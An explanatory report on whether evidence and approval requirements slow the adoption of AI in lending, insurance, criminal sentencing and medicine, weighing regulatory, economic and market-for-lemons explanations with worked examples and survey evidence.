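# Assurance requirements and the adoption of AI in credit, insurance, criminal justice and medicine

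## What has to be proved before a model may be used

Assurance is the evidence and argument given to someone other than the developer to show that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is fit for a stated use. An assurance requirement is a demand for such evidence before or during use. It can come from a law, a regulator, a court, an insurer or a buyer. Lending, insurance, criminal justice and medicine all have such requirements because a wrong answer can deny a person a loan, affordable insurance, liberty or a timely diagnosis.

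People disagree about whether assurance requirements are what limits the adoption of AI in these fields. A capable tool may also go unused because nobody pays for it, it interrupts the work of its intended users, the data it needs are missing, or nobody wants to be liable for its errors.

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks and communicating the results. Communication distinguishes assurance from ordinary testing, whose results a developer can keep private. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), developers, the firms that deploy a system and independent third parties can all provide assurance, though third parties complain that firms will not always give them the access they need. The evidence therefore often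 comes from a party that benefits from a good result.

### Five kinds of proof

The most familiar requirement is accuracy on new cases. A model fitted to past loans will look good on those same loans, so validation tests it on people or cases that its builders did not use. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that splitting one dataset at random into a training part and a test part can leave the same quirk in both, so that the model passes without being able to do the task. They want evidence that carries over to the people, period and workflow in which an institution will use the model. Wisconsin lacked such evidence for COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the state's judges were seeing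 COMPAS scores although Wisconsin had never tested the program on its own population. Tests must also account for outcome lag, the time between a decision and the event that shows whether it was right, such as a default or a cancer.

Soundness of design concerns whether a model measures what its users think it measures. Arrest records reflect offending, but they also reflect where the police look and what they write down. Predicting arrests accurately therefore does not show that a model can identify who is dangerous. Mukundan and colleagues explain why more records of the same kind do not help. Let *o* stand for everything on record and *z* for the hidden trait. Any rule *q(z | o)* that links the two yields a joint distribution *p(o)q(z | o)*, and all of these distributions agree exactly on the recorded part, *p(o)*. The correct rule cannot be determined from the records alone, so someone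 has to defend the link on other grounds. This is sometimes easy. Diabetic retinopathy, for example, is a clinically defined disease with visible signs in the retina, so software that looks for it in photographs of the eye has a clear biological basis. But high accuracy on stored photographs does not establish that the software can guide referrals in a particular clinic.

A person whom a model has turned down may also want the reasons for that decision. American credit law entitles refused applicants to a statement of those reasons. Criminal defendants can get less. In *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case about COMPAS, Wisconsin's highest court held that a defendant may contest the scores in his report but has no right to examine how the algorithm calculates them, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). An accurate, well-designed model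 can still fail to meet a demand for reasons because its maker keeps the formula secret.

Avoiding unlawful discrimination can make a model less accurate. The same court accepted that a tool predicts reoffending better if it takes gender into account, because men reoffend more often than women. Texas forbids insurers to base rates on race, creed, color, ethnicity or national origin, even if doing so would improve prediction. Checking that a model leaves out a forbidden fact is also a weaker test than comparing its results across groups, because a postcode or an occupation can act as a proxy for that fact. Regulators do not always make this comparison. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators cooperate, offers them technical reviews of insurers' rate models. According to a manual from the NAIC (2025), these reviews include no separate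 analysis of disparate impact, meaning an unequal effect on a protected group.

Monitoring after launch checks whether a model still works as conditions change, such as when a lender enters a new market or a hospital buys a new scanner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, listed evaluation before sale and monitoring after sale as separate topics in an August discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Monitoring cannot by itself delay a launch, but a firm that expects years of it may decide not to launch.

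A single law may require several of these proofs. As Mukundan and colleagues summarise it, the European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems on testing, bias, accuracy, human oversight and the assumptions behind the data. NIST, the American standards institute, covers some of the same topics in voluntary guidance.

### Four legal forms

An approving body is anyone with the power to refuse the use of a model. The four fields differ a good deal in who holds that power and when they can exercise it.

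Medical devices need authorisation before sale, which the FDA grants by three routes. Under 510(k) clearance, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for devices with the highest risk. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 listed AI devices, of which 1,195 (96%) came through 510(k). Some decision-support software needs no authorisation because a 2016 statute puts it outside the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets that statute.

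Insurers in the United States file their rates with state regulators, and the NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025) shows how much the rules differ between states. Under prior approval, which California applies to car insurance, an insurer must wait for the regulator to approve a rate, although silence for a set number of days can count as approval. Under "file and use", an insurer may charge a rate once it has filed it, but the regulator can still object later. Under "use and file", it may charge the rate before filing it. Wyoming requires no filing in a competitive market.

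Texas is a file-and-use state. According to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Property and Casualty Rate Reviews*, department staff reviewed 2,078 filings in 2025 and disapproved none. A regulator can still press insurers hard without formally refusing a filing. The staff asked for more information on 81% of the filings, and insurers withdrew 126, some of them at the department's request. The totals cover every kind of rate change, so they don't show how filings with a complex predictive model fared.

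Banks approve their own models. A bank's validation team tests and challenges the models its colleagues build, as part of model risk management, and government supervisors examine how well the bank does this. Their current text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is not itself enforceable, but a bank can still face action if its neglect of its models amounts to an unsafe practice.

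Criminal justice relies largely on court challenges, which come after a model is already in use. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. A judge later cited Eric Loomis's high scores, among other factors, when ruling out probation, and Loomis argued that a sentence based partly on a secret formula denied him due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, ruling that judges may consider such a score as long as it does not determine whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. The defendant must bring the challenge and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on something improper. A proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence, Rule 707, would have required more of the party offering the evidence. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*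 reports that the responsible committee sent the draft back for further study in June 2026.

### Capability, authorisation, adoption and intensity of use

Capability is what a model can do in tests, which researchers measure by its error rate. Authorisation is formal permission to market or use the model. Adoption is the share of decisions or cases in which the model is used, and intensity is how much adopters use it. People often use figures for one of these as if they measured another, which makes arguments about delay hard to settle.

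The FDA's list of authorised AI-based medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The list is incomplete because staff compile it mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page. Being on the list does not show that a device improves patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every device cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as death or readmission.

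Insurance claims measure adoption more directly. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for bills for AI software in the 2018 to 2023 claims of about 16 million privately insured American adults. They found 14,133 uses in 8,272 patients, or about one adult in 1,900. Annual use rose from 335 to 6,939, and one service, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, made up three quarters of the total. Most of the 16 million did not need a heart scan, so one in 1,900 is not the rate of use among suitable patients. The count also misses software that hospitals use without billing for it separately.

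Outside medicine, most figures on AI adoption come from surveys, which seem to contradict each other. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three figures for late 2025. About 18% of American firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. Allen attributes much of the spread to firm size, because companies with 250 or more employees adopt most and have 56% of the jobs, though they are only 0.9% of firms. But firm size cannot explain all of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, weights the Census survey by employment, which raises the figure from 18% to 32%, still far short of 78%. The rest presumably comes from differences in who answers and how the question is worded. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*,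 likewise attribute most of an older gap, between 35–40% of workers and 5–7% of firms, to measurement.

Daily use is lower than any of the headline rates, at only 12% of workers in Allen's comparison. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but that at least half use it in only 40% of occupations.

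In May 2026, 33.9% of businesses in the heavily supervised finance and insurance sector used AI, against 19.8% of businesses nationally, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures do not show that assurance requirements do no harm in the sector, because the survey asks about AI in any business function. An insurer whose staff draft letters with a chatbot counts as a user even if it uses no AI in pricing. To measure how a requirement affects underwriting, we would need to know the share of policies that a model prices.

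### When a requirement is the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the constraint that would raise adoption most if it were relaxed and nothing else changed. A requirement can be slow and expensive to meet without being the bottleneck, if something else would have held adoption at the same level.

A hypothetical company has a program that flags early kidney disease from routine blood tests. Validation will take two years, securing payment from insurers three, and changing clinic workflows four. Payment is a separate step because permission to sell the program does not oblige anyone to pay for it. Even a billing code may not secure payment. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* notes that the provisional American codes for new services let clinicians record their use of AI but do not guarantee reimbursement.

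If each step can start only when the previous one has ended, the clinics begin to use the program after 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 years. Skipping validation saves two years, so they begin after seven. If all three steps start on the same day, the wait is as long as the longest step, max(2, 3, 4) = 4 years. Skipping validation then saves the company no time, because max(3, 4) is also four years.

Real projects probably mix the two patterns. If insurers will not open talks until they see the validation results, and the clinics reorganise in the meantime, the wait is max(2 + 3, 4) = 5 years.

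| How the steps run | Total wait | Saved without validation | Saved without the payment step | Saved without workflow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 9 years | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| All at once | 4 years | 0 | 0 | 1 year |
| Payment after validation, workflow alongside | 5 years | 1 year | 1 year | 0 |

In the mixed case, workflow change is the longest single step, but abolishing it would not bring the launch forward. Abolishing validation would save one year instead of two, because the clinics' four years of workflow change would then determine the launch date. Whether a step delays the launch therefore depends less on its length than on which steps have to wait for others.

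The "without validation" case also assumes that repealing the legal requirement would eliminate the study without slowing the insurers' decision. Insurers or clinics may ask for the same study themselves, which would add the two years back. Or the insurers may go ahead without it but take longer to decide. If they need five years instead of three, the total with the stages run one after another is 0 + 5 + 4 = 9 years, the same as before.

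Some constraints limit how widely a model is used but have little effect on when its use begins. If insurers never agree to pay for the kidney program, it may reach only the few clinics that can fund it themselves. Faster validation would get it to those clinics sooner but would not increase their number.

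## The view that proof requirements set the pace

The best-known argument that AI spreads slowly where errors have serious consequences comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because workplaces, habits and laws had to change too. Inventing a method, building a product on it and getting people to use the product are separate steps, and doing the first quickly does not speed up the other two.

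They also make the stronger claim that medicine, credit and criminal justice have "extremely strong safety-related speed limits in highly consequential tasks". They argue that institutions making serious predictions about people still rely on decades-old statistical methods because nobody can foresee all the ways a complex model will fail. Regulators respond to that worry by setting conditions for using a model. A more capable model must still meet those conditions, so progress in AI will not by itself shorten the delay.

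### Old statistics in serious decisions

The evidence about old models comes from an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). Wang, Kapoor and colleagues searched 387 sources for cases in which an institution uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then acts on the prediction. The sources included the top 100 *New York Times* results for "algorithm", papers from a leading machine-learning conference and data-science contests with prizes above $50,000. The search found 47 applications, including bail decisions, child-welfare investigations, hiring and life insurance.

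Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked on that paper, report that most such applications use regression, which adds up a small number of hand-picked facts about a person, each with a fixed weight. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, are rare, and the two found no transformers, the design behind today's language models. They conclude that adoption in these fields lags invention by decades.

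The list doesn't fully support that conclusion. Wang and colleagues wanted to show that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. The coding procedure they describe sorts applications by whether they fit the definition and doesn't classify the models. An application could be listed because an academic paper had proposed it or a contest had used it, even if no institution had adopted it. The search also ended in February 2023, just as generative AI was beginning to spread.

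Some of the paper's own case studies are exceptions. The online lending company Upstart feeds more than 1,600 facts about each applicant into its model. Facebook used a random forest to flag users at risk of suicide, and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania planned to use one for part of its child-welfare tool. The authors picked their eight cases for importance and reach, so the cases are not a fair sample of the 47. Still, the picture of serious decisions relying on simple models is probably right for the early 2020s, but "decades" is an impression rather than a measurement.

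### From safety to legal requirements

Safety could favour old models because a person can read a regression with ten inputs and notice when one of the weights makes no sense. Wang and colleagues recount the case of a model for predicting hospital readmission that had learned to treat asthma patients as low-risk. These patients did have low risk in the hospital's records, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. Testing the model on more records from the same hospital would have confirmed the pattern, and a hospital that acted on it might have withheld that care. Someone reading the model's weights could catch this error. It is much easier to miss in a model with thousands of interacting inputs, as happened with Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals used before outsiders found it far less accurate than advertised.

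The argument's next step, from safety to regulation, is less well supported. Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulation "often" enforces the limits, and give as examples the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. But a careful hospital would want evidence about a sepsis alarm even if no law required it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not separate the law's effect from the hospital's own caution, and they say more empirical work is needed on why the lag exists.

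Narayanan and Kapoor have since adjusted the theory without giving it up. In a September 2025 post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they concede that they were wrong to attribute the feeling of sudden change to a cognitive bias. Internet users in the 1990s had years to get used to the technology while prices fell, whereas a new AI capability now reaches everyone on the day of its release. They think this has made diffusion slightly faster. They also accept that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

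The same post responds to the claim that doctors have adopted AI quickly. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor say that malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation keep doctors from handing over their decisions. Only device regulation is clearly an assurance requirement, since liability and professional codes would still bind a doctor who used a fully validated tool.

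In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list the need to build products, change workflows and navigate regulation as separate limits on the speed of adoption, without ranking them. The view that proof requirements set the pace is therefore stronger than what its best-known advocates now claim for the economy as a whole. It is closest to what they wrote about high-stakes predictions.

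### The same diagnosis from industry

Some industry groups agree that the requirements cause delay and consider much of it wasteful. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents American retail banks, responded to a White House science office request for information on which federal rules were holding back AI. It complained mainly about the guidance on model risk management that bank supervisors issued in 2011.

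Under that guidance, a bank documents and tests a model before using it and has an independent party review the validation. The association argued that these demands delay "even the lowest-risk AI models". Banks were unsure whether a program that drafts text counts as a model, since the guidance defines a model by its "quantitative estimates". Smaller banks could not get large AI vendors to explain how their products had been built and tested. Examiners could fault a bank's paperwork even when nothing had gone wrong, while regulators usually contacted a lender without a bank charter only after it had broken a law.

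The association is an interested party, and its testimony gives no figure for the length of the delays when it discusses the guidance. Its requests were also mild. It called the existing framework sound, opposed a comprehensive overhaul and asked supervisors to confirm that the lowest-risk models could go without independent review. It also wanted the same principles applied to lenders outside the banking system, which would add requirements for its members' competitors. If the industry thought validation was the main thing keeping AI out of banks, it would presumably have asked for more. The Federal Reserve revised its guidance the following year, so the complaint concerns the older text.

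Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this criticism, calling it a credible concern that rules for high-risk AI may become so onerous that they end in "runaway bureaucracy". They disagree with the bankers about whether the delay improves safety enough to be worthwhile. Both sides assume that the requirements slow adoption, and their disagreement matters only if that is true.

### Why proof is slow

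Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean test, the highest failure rate that is still believable at 95% confidence is the one that would have produced such a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If there are no failures in 300 cases, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 47,000 cases if there is one failure.

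A model that only just meets the standard, with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. A model twice as good has a 22% chance, and even one that fails once in 100,000 cases has only a 74% chance. A developer therefore needs either a much better model than the standard demands or a much larger test.

Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards the total. If the failure is a missed cancer and five in every 1,000 people screened have cancer, finding 30,000 cancers means screening six million people. Independent cases are also hard to get. A scanner's faults can affect the scans of every patient examined on it, so 30,000 patients from one scanner provide less evidence than 30,000 from many hospitals.

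A test must also wait for the outcomes the model predicts. According to Wang and colleagues' table of cases, the bail version of COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years, and Allegheny County's tool predicts foster placement or repeated referrals over the same period. If a model predicts a two-year outcome and an agency handles 10,000 suitable cases a year, collecting 30,000 cases takes three years, and the last result arrives at the end of the fifth. With three such agencies, collection takes one year and the whole test takes three, but adding more agencies cannot bring the total below two years.

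By then the developer will have newer models, and the evidence will be about an old one. If every new model has to be proved from scratch, an institution may well keep the one it has already proved. This is the most plausible way for a lag of a few years to grow into a much longer one.

Using old records avoids the wait, since their outcomes are already known. But a lender's records show defaults only among the people it lent to, so they cannot show how a model would do with applicants it used to refuse. A large dataset can still be unrepresentative. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that some places using it have rates of violent reoffending less than a tenth of the rate in those data, and that its risk thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

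The rule of three matters when somebody has to prove that a system meant to act alone will almost never make a certain grave mistake. Credit scores and reoffending scores are often wrong, and nobody requires an error rate as low as one in 10,000 from them. Showing that one model is right 70% of the time and another 65% takes roughly 1,400 cases for each by the usual statistical standards, and a large lender has many times that number. In lending, then, the outcome lag and the missing data on refused applicants slow proof down much more than the size of the test does.

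Time spent checking a tool's output can also cancel the tool's benefit, even when no regulator has refused it. For *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers in industries such as aerospace, cars and medical devices about AI tools that turn written specifications into design diagrams. The tools produced drafts in minutes, but the drafts came without explanations, so the engineers compared every diagram with the specification by hand, which took some of them weeks. Three of the ten had stopped using the tools. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and some of the trouble came from poor quality, since the diagrams often left out parts of the system. More accurate diagrams would need fewer corrections, but engineers working to a safety standard would still have to check them.

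### What researchers have measured

Direct evidence on how much the requirements delay or reduce adoption is scarce. The closest thing to a measurement of regulatory delay comes from medical devices in general. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Stern (2017) compared FDA approval times for the first high-risk device of a new kind and for later devices of that kind. The pioneers waited 7.2 months longer, or 34%, which implies a review of about 21 months for a follower and 28 for a pioneer. Stern estimates that a delay of that length costs more than 7% of what a company spends to bring such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, which would make sense if they can least afford to wait.

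That is good evidence that a requirement can slow new technology and deter some companies. But the technology's novelty explained little of the pioneers' extra wait, whereas reviews became shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Much of the wait therefore seems to come from uncertainty about what the pioneers had to prove, which is not quite the cause the thesis supposes. An agency can reduce that uncertainty without lowering its standard.

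A seven-month delay is serious for a young company, but it is far shorter than decades. The study compares only devices that the FDA eventually approved, so it leaves out products that companies abandoned or never started, and the full effect may be larger. But few AI devices have had to follow the route that Stern studied, since 96% of those in the count cited earlier came through 510(k) clearance.

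The other direct test is an experiment on managers. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 American managers in August 2019, all at businesses with at least 50 employees in health care, retail or transport. Each manager read a short text, chosen at random. A control group read about the challenges of using AI, including bias and safety, with no mention of regulation. The other four groups read about one of the following:

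- a proposed federal law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have
- the plans of the agency for their own industry, which for health care meant FDA approval before sale
- existing law, such as liability for negligence and the ban on discrimination in employment
- California's data privacy law

The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, from zero to ten or more. The average was 3.4. Reading about the general law lowered the number by 0.55, or 16%. The reminder of existing law lowered it by slightly more, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The privacy text had a clear effect only after the researchers adjusted for the characteristics of managers and firms. The effect of the text about the manager's own regulator was smaller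 and not statistically significant.

This result fits the thesis poorly. FDA approval is the purest assurance requirement of the four, yet the agency texts discouraged managers least. The text on existing law discouraged them most, although it announced no new demand for proof and only pointed out that a company could be sued. The managers seem to have reacted more to liability and vague obligations than to a named agency with a known procedure, which fits Stern's finding about published guidelines. The agency texts may still have had an effect. About 530 of the managers worked in health care, so only a hundred or so can have read the FDA text, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group that small. The agency texts also differed in substance, since the one for transport described a regulator that wanted to remove barriers.

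Most of the drop came from firms with revenue below $10 million. Reading about regulation seems to have made managers more cautious about AI rather than led them to abandon it, since planned spending on AI did not fall significantly in any group. Managers who had read about the general law moved about three percentage points of their AI budget into developing a strategy, and the groups that read about regulation planned to spend less on training staff and buying ready-made software.

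In the final version of the study, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) concentrated on the trade-off between ethical concern and adoption. Their Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, reports that all four texts lowered managers' intention to adopt AI, and notes that the study measured intentions, not behaviour. The managers responded three years before ChatGPT and had only a few minutes to answer, with no real product or competitor to consider. The experiment shows that thinking about law makes managers more hesitant, but it can't show how many projects a requirement has stopped.

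### Old models without strict rules

The thesis is weakest where it infers from the continued use of old models that regulation is slowing the adoption of new ones. Institutions may keep using regression because newer methods would gain them little. Suppose a new model would save a lender $1 million, but would cost $1.5 million to install and another $1 million to validate. The lender would reject it even if validation were free. If the model would save $2 million instead, the lender would still reject it, but would adopt it if validation were free. The lender keeps the old model in both cases, so its continued use doesn't show whether the cost of validation prevented the change.

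Wang and colleagues supply considerable evidence that the gains from complex models are often small. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, found that such models did only slightly better than regression, and it kept regression because people can interpret it. In criminal justice, a formula with two inputs came close to the accuracy of COMPAS, which had access to 137 inputs. Another research team used thousands of facts about each child to try to predict how the children's lives would turn out, and machine learning did about as well as simple linear models with a few variables. Events like these may depend too much on chance and unrecorded factors for a better method to help.

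FICO's choice does not settle the question. FICO cited interpretability, and American lenders must give refused applicants reasons. When two models predict almost equally well, even a mild requirement can determine the choice between them. The requirement would then explain why the old model remains in use, but removing it would improve predictions very little. FICO also sells regression scores, so it was judging alternatives to its own product.

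A better test is to compare fields that have strict rules with fields that have loose ones. If approval requirements kept models old, the oldest models should be in the fields where approval is hardest to get. COMPAS fits that pattern poorly. Wisconsin adopted it without local testing or outside approval, so a demanding validation process was not what kept a better model out of the state's courts. Upstart's model, which uses 1,600 inputs, was developed in consumer lending, under some of the oldest anti-discrimination rules in the economy.

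Upstart also faced a requirement that did hinder it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had given the company a letter protecting it from fair-lending charges over its model. In 2022 Upstart changed the model without waiting for the bureau's approval, and the bureau withdrew the letter. The company evidently preferred a faster update to legal protection, and the rules let it make that choice.

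An old model can also handle nearly all of an institution's decisions. SCOR, a reinsurance company, advertises that human underwriters deal with fewer than 5% of the life-insurance applications that go through its Velogica system, and Upstart has said that 73% of its loans are fully automated. These are sales claims, but they are about adoption. Requirements may have influenced which kind of model a firm uses but done little to stop it from automating.

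Small gains are a much less convincing explanation for slow adoption where the input is an image, because a regression on ten recorded facts cannot analyse a retinal photograph. Wang and colleagues' list omits most work on images because it covers only predictions of future events, not the detection of existing disease. Medicine is the field where a regulator most clearly controls whether a model can be sold, yet even there the billed use of authorised software was tiny up to 2023. Hospitals and insurers may have been waiting for evidence that the FDA had not required, such as the outcome studies that Lunde found missing for nearly all the devices.

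## Three rival views and where they part

A hospital may leave an authorised program unused because it lacks the money to buy it or the staff to fit it into a working day, rather than because it lacks evidence. Many economists who study new technology think these obstacles matter most. Two other groups also reject the idea that proof determines how fast AI is adopted. One holds that assurance requirements help AI to spread, and the other that they will not last.

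### Other constraints bind sooner

Economists call electricity and the internet general purpose technologies. Many industries can use them, but each has to invent new processes, products and skills to do so. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, argue that the cost of this "co-invention" and the potential gains determine which firms adopt. In a study they cite of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000, complex internal systems were more common in big cities, where expertise is easier to find, while email and web browsing were somewhat more common in smaller places, which gained most from cheap communication. Hospitals that bought electronic records without many health-technology workers nearby had much higher costs and little benefit even six years later.

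Official statistics miss much of this effort. Suppose a hospital moves a tenth of its staff time from treating patients to redesigning its wards around a new program. Its measured output falls, because the accounts leave out the new way of working. Output later rises with no recorded investment to explain it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named the pattern after the shape of its graph. Once they counted hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. That is good evidence that such investment is large. But validation studies are intangible investments too, and the estimate can't show which part of the investment delays firms.

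Better predictions can also set colleagues against each other. Agrawal and colleagues take as their example an AI built from 246,265 emergency visits, which predicted heart attacks better than the hospital's doctors did. A doctor can send a patient home, order a stress test for about $4,000, or go straight to catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries, for about $28,000. Agrawal and colleagues assign rough payoffs to doctors and administrators, for illustration only. If *p* is the patient's chance of a heart attack, their figures imply these payoffs in dollars:

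| | Stress test first | Straight to catheterisation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 140,400 − 29,900*p* | 122,000 |
| Administration | 19,285*p* − 1,085 | 21,500*p* − 1,500 |

The doctor prefers to start with a stress test until *p* reaches 18,400/29,900, or about 62%. The administration prefers it only until *p* reaches 415/2,215, or about 19%, so they disagree between those two values. At today's 15% both want the stress test, and with a nearly perfect AI both would send a high-risk patient straight to catheterisation. An AI that is much better than today's doctors but short of that accuracy puts patients in the disputed range. The administration could stop offering stress tests, but the doctors might resist, and the administration might prefer to do without the AI. There might then never be enough data to make the AI accurate enough to end the dispute.

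Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021) show in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* that people who act on predictions make more varied decisions, which causes trouble wherever other people's work depends on those decisions. An organisation can limit the trouble by separating its tasks, but it then loses the benefits of coordination. AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* gives the historical case of AT&T, which was slow to automate its telephone switchboards because nearly every other activity in the company depended on the operators.

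In medicine, who pays for AI also matters. Pfeffer, Hoff and Shah (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, point out that hospitals have small technology budgets, so vendors devise business models to subsidise adoption. Pfeffer and colleagues expect the resulting incentives to raise the total cost of care.

The most useful evidence for this view comes from software that mostly needs no FDA authorisation. Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis (2025), in *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals*, found that 27% of American hospitals used AI in their operations and only 14% employed workers with AI skills. Device regulation can hardly explain why most hospitals did not use AI in their operations. Adoption was higher in large hospitals and metropolitan areas, as it had been for the business internet and electronic records.

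This could be called the complements view, since economists use "complements" for the things that make a technology worth having. These complements are hard to separate from evidence that the technology works. An insurer may refuse to pay because it wants a study of patient outcomes, and a doctor may resist a program because nobody has tested it on patients like hers. Both are assurance requirements too. The view is also hard to refute, because after any failure somebody can name a missing complement. A fair test needs cases where the money and the workflow were already in place.

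General-purpose AI needs less reorganisation than older systems did. According to *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026), AI that helps with single tasks spreads quickly because it fits into existing workflows, but drafts written faster still have to wait for approval. If so, better AI could make approval a tighter constraint.

### Buyers wait for someone to vouch for quality

A requirement can also create a market. The argument goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), in which the economist George Akerlof imagined used cars whose quality *x* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every sale could benefit both, but only the owner knows *x*.

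At a price *p* of up to 2, owners offer only the cars they value at *p* or less, which have an average quality of *p*/2. A buyer values the average car offered at 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. At a price above 2, owners offer every car, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no cars sell at any price, although they would all sell if buyers could see their quality and had enough money.

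Suppose an inspector bans every car of quality below *m*. The average quality on offer at price *p* becomes (*m* + *p*)/2, which a buyer values at 0.75(*m* + *p*), so buyers will pay *p* as long as it is no more than 3*m*. Owners of the best cars will sell only at a price of 2, so the inspector needs *m* = 2/3 to bring them into the market. Banning the worst third of the cars therefore raises sales from zero to two thirds of the cars. If buyers could already judge quality, the same ban would reduce sales by a third.

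A hospital choosing a diagnostic program is in much the same position as Akerlof's buyer, because the vendor knows more than the hospital does about how the program performed elsewhere. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the CDEI, a UK government advisory centre, applies this argument to AI. Buyers who cannot check a vendor's claims may forgo good systems as well as bad ones. Tech Monitor compares AI assurance to the old list of ships that merchants and insurers used to judge whether a vessel could carry its cargo safely.

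This can happen without a new law. The trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now ask for assurance evidence before investing in a company, and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover.

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's technology department (DSIT), estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the country and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. Demand was most developed in risk-sensitive sectors that already used assurance, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44% were comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing rules. Members of the public often wanted a shortcut, such as a familiar brand or a quality mark, rather than the details.

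These figures show that firms buy assurance, but not that assurance makes them use more AI. DSIT itself expects the reverse effect, with the growth of AI increasing demand for assurance. Financial firms may also buy assurance because their supervisors insist on it.

Buyers who can't judge quality sometimes buy anyway, as the wide use of Epic's inaccurate sepsis model showed. Epic was already a familiar supplier of hospital software, and Akerlof lists brands among his remedies, along with guarantees, chains and licences. In this case, hospitals seem to have adopted the model because of the brand, which didn't ensure its quality. CDEI calls this misplaced trust. A public standard might have prevented it, but it would have done so by reducing the use of a bad product, not by increasing adoption.

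Akerlof's problem does not always justify a compulsory standard either. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger modelled markets in which consumers know less than sellers and found that a minimum standard may or may not benefit society. A vendor that offered to pay for its program's mistakes might reassure a hospital at lower cost than a compulsory standard would.

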